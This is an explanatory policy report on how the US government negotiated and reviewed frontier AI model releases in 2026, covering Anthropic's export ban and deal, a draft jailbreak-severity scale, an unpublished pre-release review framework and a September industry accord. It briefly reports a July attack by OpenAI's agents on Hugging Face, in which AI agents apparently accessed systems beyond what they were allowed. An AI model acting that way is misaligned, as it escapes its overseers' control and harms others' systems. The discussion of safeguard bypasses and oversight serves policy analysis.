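A bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026 uses the same basic elements as the state laws and would block states from regulating AI development for three years, according to CSIS. Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but wanted a federal law to override state ones. If Congress passed the bill as drafted, companies would have to follow one national version of their earlier promises, and for three years no state could add the audits or the duty to halt that California and New York left out.

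## Negotiated releases of frontier AI models in the United States in 2026

While California and New York were settling laws for all large developers, federal officials dealt with AI models one at a time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, and it lifted the ban 18 days later after the company made several promises. The government has since completed a framework for reviewing models before release, and in September President Trump signed an accord with six technology companies. Both look as if they could turn one company's terms into terms for everyone, but they are less closely linked to the Anthropic deal than the order of events suggests.

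### Testing by agreement and the June order

Federal testing of frontier models began with private agreements that NIST, a standards agency within the Commerce Department, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for publishing test results or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does this testing.

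Trump set up a broader arrangement in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. He had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the final text as a scaled-back version of that draft.

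The order concerns models with advanced abilities in cybersecurity, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which of them count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

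- ask whether a model it is building counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order also rules out reading this part of it as authority for a mandatory licence or permit to release AI models.

Under the executive order's wording, the 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so a developer that used the whole process could wait well over a month to release it publicly. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as running up to public release. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus in Congress, complained that companies could still release powerful models under the order.

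Lawyers expected the voluntary scheme to grow. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it creates, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for it in their release schedules. These predictions, like Baker Donelson's advice to makers of driverless cars, come from firms that sell compliance work. The Congressional Research Service noted that the scheme could fall short if developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

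### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

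US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export. The ban therefore covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Accounts differ on how fully Lutnick explained the decision. Bloomberg said his letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, although he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, describes a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both can be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

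The government eased the ban in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list covered more than 100, all US companies or federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He did not elaborate, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

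OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-5.6 during the same episode. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June the company gave the model to a short list of government-approved partners. The export controls did not apply to OpenAI.

Anthropic had already launched its models when it learned that it needed a licence, whereas Zoox knew before it applied for its exemption that its car broke existing rules. The criticism of retroactive policymaking is therefore stronger here than for most one-off approvals, even though the wait was only eighteen days, compared with 342 for Zoox.

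### What Anthropic promised

There are two public accounts of the terms. Anthropic listed four commitments in its post of 30 June, and DW reported three from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. The table matches the commitments by subject and adds subsequent public developments up to early December.

| Subject | Anthropic's post | Lutnick's letter | What followed in public |
|---|---|---|---|
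| Testing before release | Early access to models that advance the frontier in national security areas, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | A review framework, still unpublished in October |
| Security problems | Investigate serious bypasses and misuse, notify officials, and share new safeguards for testing | Detect and address risks, and report malicious activity | A draft scale for rating bypasses |
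| Research | Dedicated teams and computing power for joint work | Not listed | Nothing specific |
| Industry standard | Work with government and rivals towards a shared, voluntary standard | Not listed | An accord in September, on different terms |

The controls covered two models, but Anthropic's promise to cooperate extends to future ones. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause training, and did so four months before this deal, but dropping the promises in Lutnick's letter would be much riskier.

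Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Anthropic's customers bore some of the burden of the deal.

Bove describes the result as a fragile truce. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Politico reported that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. The company was preparing to go public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to settle, whether or not it thought the controls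 were justified.

### A scale for rating bypasses

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners helping to develop the scale. Without an agreed scale, developers and officials could not easily settle how serious the June report was.

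The draft has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

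The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, they stop there and rate it 0.

That rule ties every rating to what other products can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure the extra harm one jailbreak can do. But as public models improve, the rating of any given behaviour falls, so the standard can loosen without anyone deciding to change it.

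The scale also supports Anthropic's position in the June dispute. The company maintained that several weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, could do the same things. If so, the incident would probably have rated 0. The Commerce Department could reply that those models had fewer dangerous capabilities behind their safeguards. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could indicate larger ones. The draft allows for that argument, since assessors may raise a rating when the scores seem to understate the real risk.

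If officials used the scale to decide when to restrict a model, it would affect every developer with similar products, including those that did not help write it. No regulator appears to have adopted it by early December 2026.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but was still keeping it secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

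The case for that label is that, although no law requires developers to submit a model for review, those who skip it now know from the events of June that the Commerce Department can halt a release by letter. Lutnick's wording also supports the critics. He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported.

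The administration formally maintains that it does not license AI models. The June order disclaims any such power, and the White House has said that it neither approved nor disapproved a release. This position is harder to maintain for Anthropic than for companies such as OpenAI, because Anthropic's models were under a formal licence requirement when Lutnick wrote of approving one of them. But that requirement ended on 30 June, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that neither model needs a licence any longer.

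Lawyers have also doubted the legal basis of the June controls. The order's own disclaimer prevents it from providing one, so the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent six days after the ban, called this "a significant new application" of the export powers, with consequences for the whole US industry. The difficulty is that a law about transfers to foreigners ended up removing a product from American users too. In the department's favour, the law covers technology as well as goods, and Anthropic chose to suspend everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones.

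According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. The controls ended before any court had to decide whether they were lawful, so they are a weak legal precedent, though still a strong practical warning. Deacon's point that agencies must give reasons and treat similar cases alike helps the next developer only if that developer can see the reasons.

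Anthropic's account is surprisingly favourable to the government, given that the company had just lost its main products for more than two weeks. Anthropic wants government involvement in releases to follow "a durable, transparent process", with rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". A company that already bears special conditions gains if its rivals must bear them too, as in the model of raising rivals' costs. It also gains if written rules replace one official's discretion. Either motive would explain the request, as would a sincere concern about safety.

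### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

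Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, but its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Earlier that day Trump had promised not to support guardrails or other restrictions on AI.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed the text, but their companies did not sign. Of the three partners that Anthropic named for its jailbreak scale, only Google joined the accord.

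The original text had no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced that AI labs will hire auditors to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
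| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies agreed to hire auditors by a fixed date, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The board meeting is only an aim. The wording suggests that each company writes its own "minimum internal standards". If so, an auditor will check a company against its own standards, and California's law has the same weakness.

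Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai has an interest in accreditation, but the question is fair, because an auditor has reasons to be lenient when the company it audits chooses and pays it and no public body has accredited it.

Commentators disagree about whether companies can police themselves. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

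The accord could also forestall a law. Its signers acted together at a time of public anxiety about AI, as firms do in Maxwell and colleagues' model. In the survey experiments, however, a programme lost part of its calming effect when even a few firms stayed out, so the absence of firms as large as Microsoft and Amazon may weaken the accord's effect. The sentence about codification also gives supporters of a law something to quote, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". It is not yet clear whether the accord will do more to prevent a law or to help one pass.

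### Bills in Congress

The Congressional Research Service lists two proposals in Congress that could make testing before release mandatory. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, but it was introduced in 2025, so it was not a response to the events of 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from 2026, covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. It appears to be the bipartisan draft that the law firm Pillsbury described in June, which would also temporarily override some state AI laws.

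Pillsbury's account dates from the same month as the order, so the draft's sponsors probably settled its main terms before Anthropic reached its deal. A later version could still borrow from the deal or the accord. The Congressional Research Service suggests that legislators consider whether to keep relying on voluntary engagement or require testing, and how the Anthropic suspension affected companies' willingness to comply. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

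### Applying the five questions

The table applies the first four of the five questions for tracing a rule to an approval, with Anthropic's June deal as the approval.

| Question | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come later? | Completed later, but ordered ten days before the ban | Yes, by three months |
| Do the terms match? | Unknown, because the text is secret | Hardly |
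| Does the record cite the deal? | No public record | Press reports trace the draft to Zuckerberg |
| Does it bind other firms? | Not formally | Only the signers, and without penalties |

The fifth question, what would have happened without the deal, is easier to answer for the framework. Trump had already ordered agencies to write it by 1 August, so it would have existed anyway. Anthropic probably influenced it before the deal, by working with officials on the approach behind the order. The company reported on 30 June that this work had lasted ten weeks, which puts its start in late April. The Swiss start-up Daedalean similarly shaped European thinking on neural networks in aircraft through joint work before any approval.

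An accident, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, probably did more than the approval to shape the accord's controls on models. The companies agreed in December to controls that should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That wording fits the July attack much better than the June dispute, which was about people misusing a model. The accord is also about auditors and board committees, whereas Anthropic promised officials access to its models, reports of misuse and help with research.

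The deal may still have changed how companies behave, and GPT-5.6 is the best evidence. OpenAI limited its launch to government-approved partners two weeks after the ban on its rival's models. But the June order had already invited developers to work with officials to choose trusted partners, and Anthropic had released an earlier version of Mythos to a small group on its own initiative. OpenAI also holds models back for its own reasons, and it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke the next day of "pacing our progress", which could include not training a model at all.

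To establish that review has become compulsory in practice, researchers would need to know how many developers submit models, whether developers without government contracts do so, and what happens to those that refuse. The government could publish this information without revealing anything about the models.

### What secrecy does to safety knowledge

The June arrangements serve the regulator fairly well. Officials get early access to models and safeguards, work alongside Anthropic's staff during tests, and receive new defences to check. If other developers take part, the government can also compare different developers' products.

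Other firms get less information. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark is classified, so a developer cannot run it on its own to see where its model stands. The planned cybersecurity clearinghouse would circulate information about software flaws, which is useful to hospitals and banks, but AI developers would not learn from it how another company's safeguards failed.

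The public mostly learns what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that prompted the ban. Without the test report, outsiders cannot tell what CAISI measured or whether its view differed from that of the officials who imposed the controls.

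Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of weak points would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a published benchmark. But officials could still publish a general definition of a covered model, the steps and length of a review, the number of reviews, and how often a review led a developer to change something. The FDA similarly publishes the special controls for each type of medical device and keeps much of the makers' data private.

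Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside experts can spot a gap like the missing short-circuit test for the Boeing 787 battery only if they can see the test plan. If the classified benchmark leaves out an important kind of attack, few people could notice.

### Firms that were not at the table

A developer that helped design the framework knows roughly what officials look for. A newcomer can ask the government whether its model counts as covered, but it has to build the model before it learns what the review involves, so it can't plan its launch or budget with much confidence. Unlike Joby's rivals, AI developers outside the talks had no chance to comment on the criteria.

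The cost of matching Anthropic's promises could be a larger obstacle. Anthropic offered dedicated teams and "a significant compute allocation" for the government's tests. In a hypothetical example, support costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $50 million. If officials came to expect this support from every company, the large ones would gain an advantage without having asked for it.

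Developers that publish their model weights would struggle to meet such terms even if they had the money. Anthropic can watch for malicious use and report it because customers reach its models through its own systems or those of its cloud partners. A developer that lets anyone download a model can't see what people do with it. It also couldn't restore a safeguard or suspend access after a ban, because people would already have copies. Terms that officials negotiated with a company that controls access to its models would suit OpenAI and Google much better than these developers.

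Some features of the framework protect smaller firms. Officials decide which models it covers by measuring their cyber abilities, so a start-up with an ordinary chatbot should fall outside it. The same test can cover a powerful model that used too little computing to come under California's main duties. The first company to negotiate did not obviously benefit from doing so. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales, while OpenAI could prepare its launch knowing what had happened to Anthropic. Comparing how long officials take over Anthropic's next major model and over the first model from a developer new to the review process would give a rough measure of incumbent advantage, but the government has not published the necessary dates.
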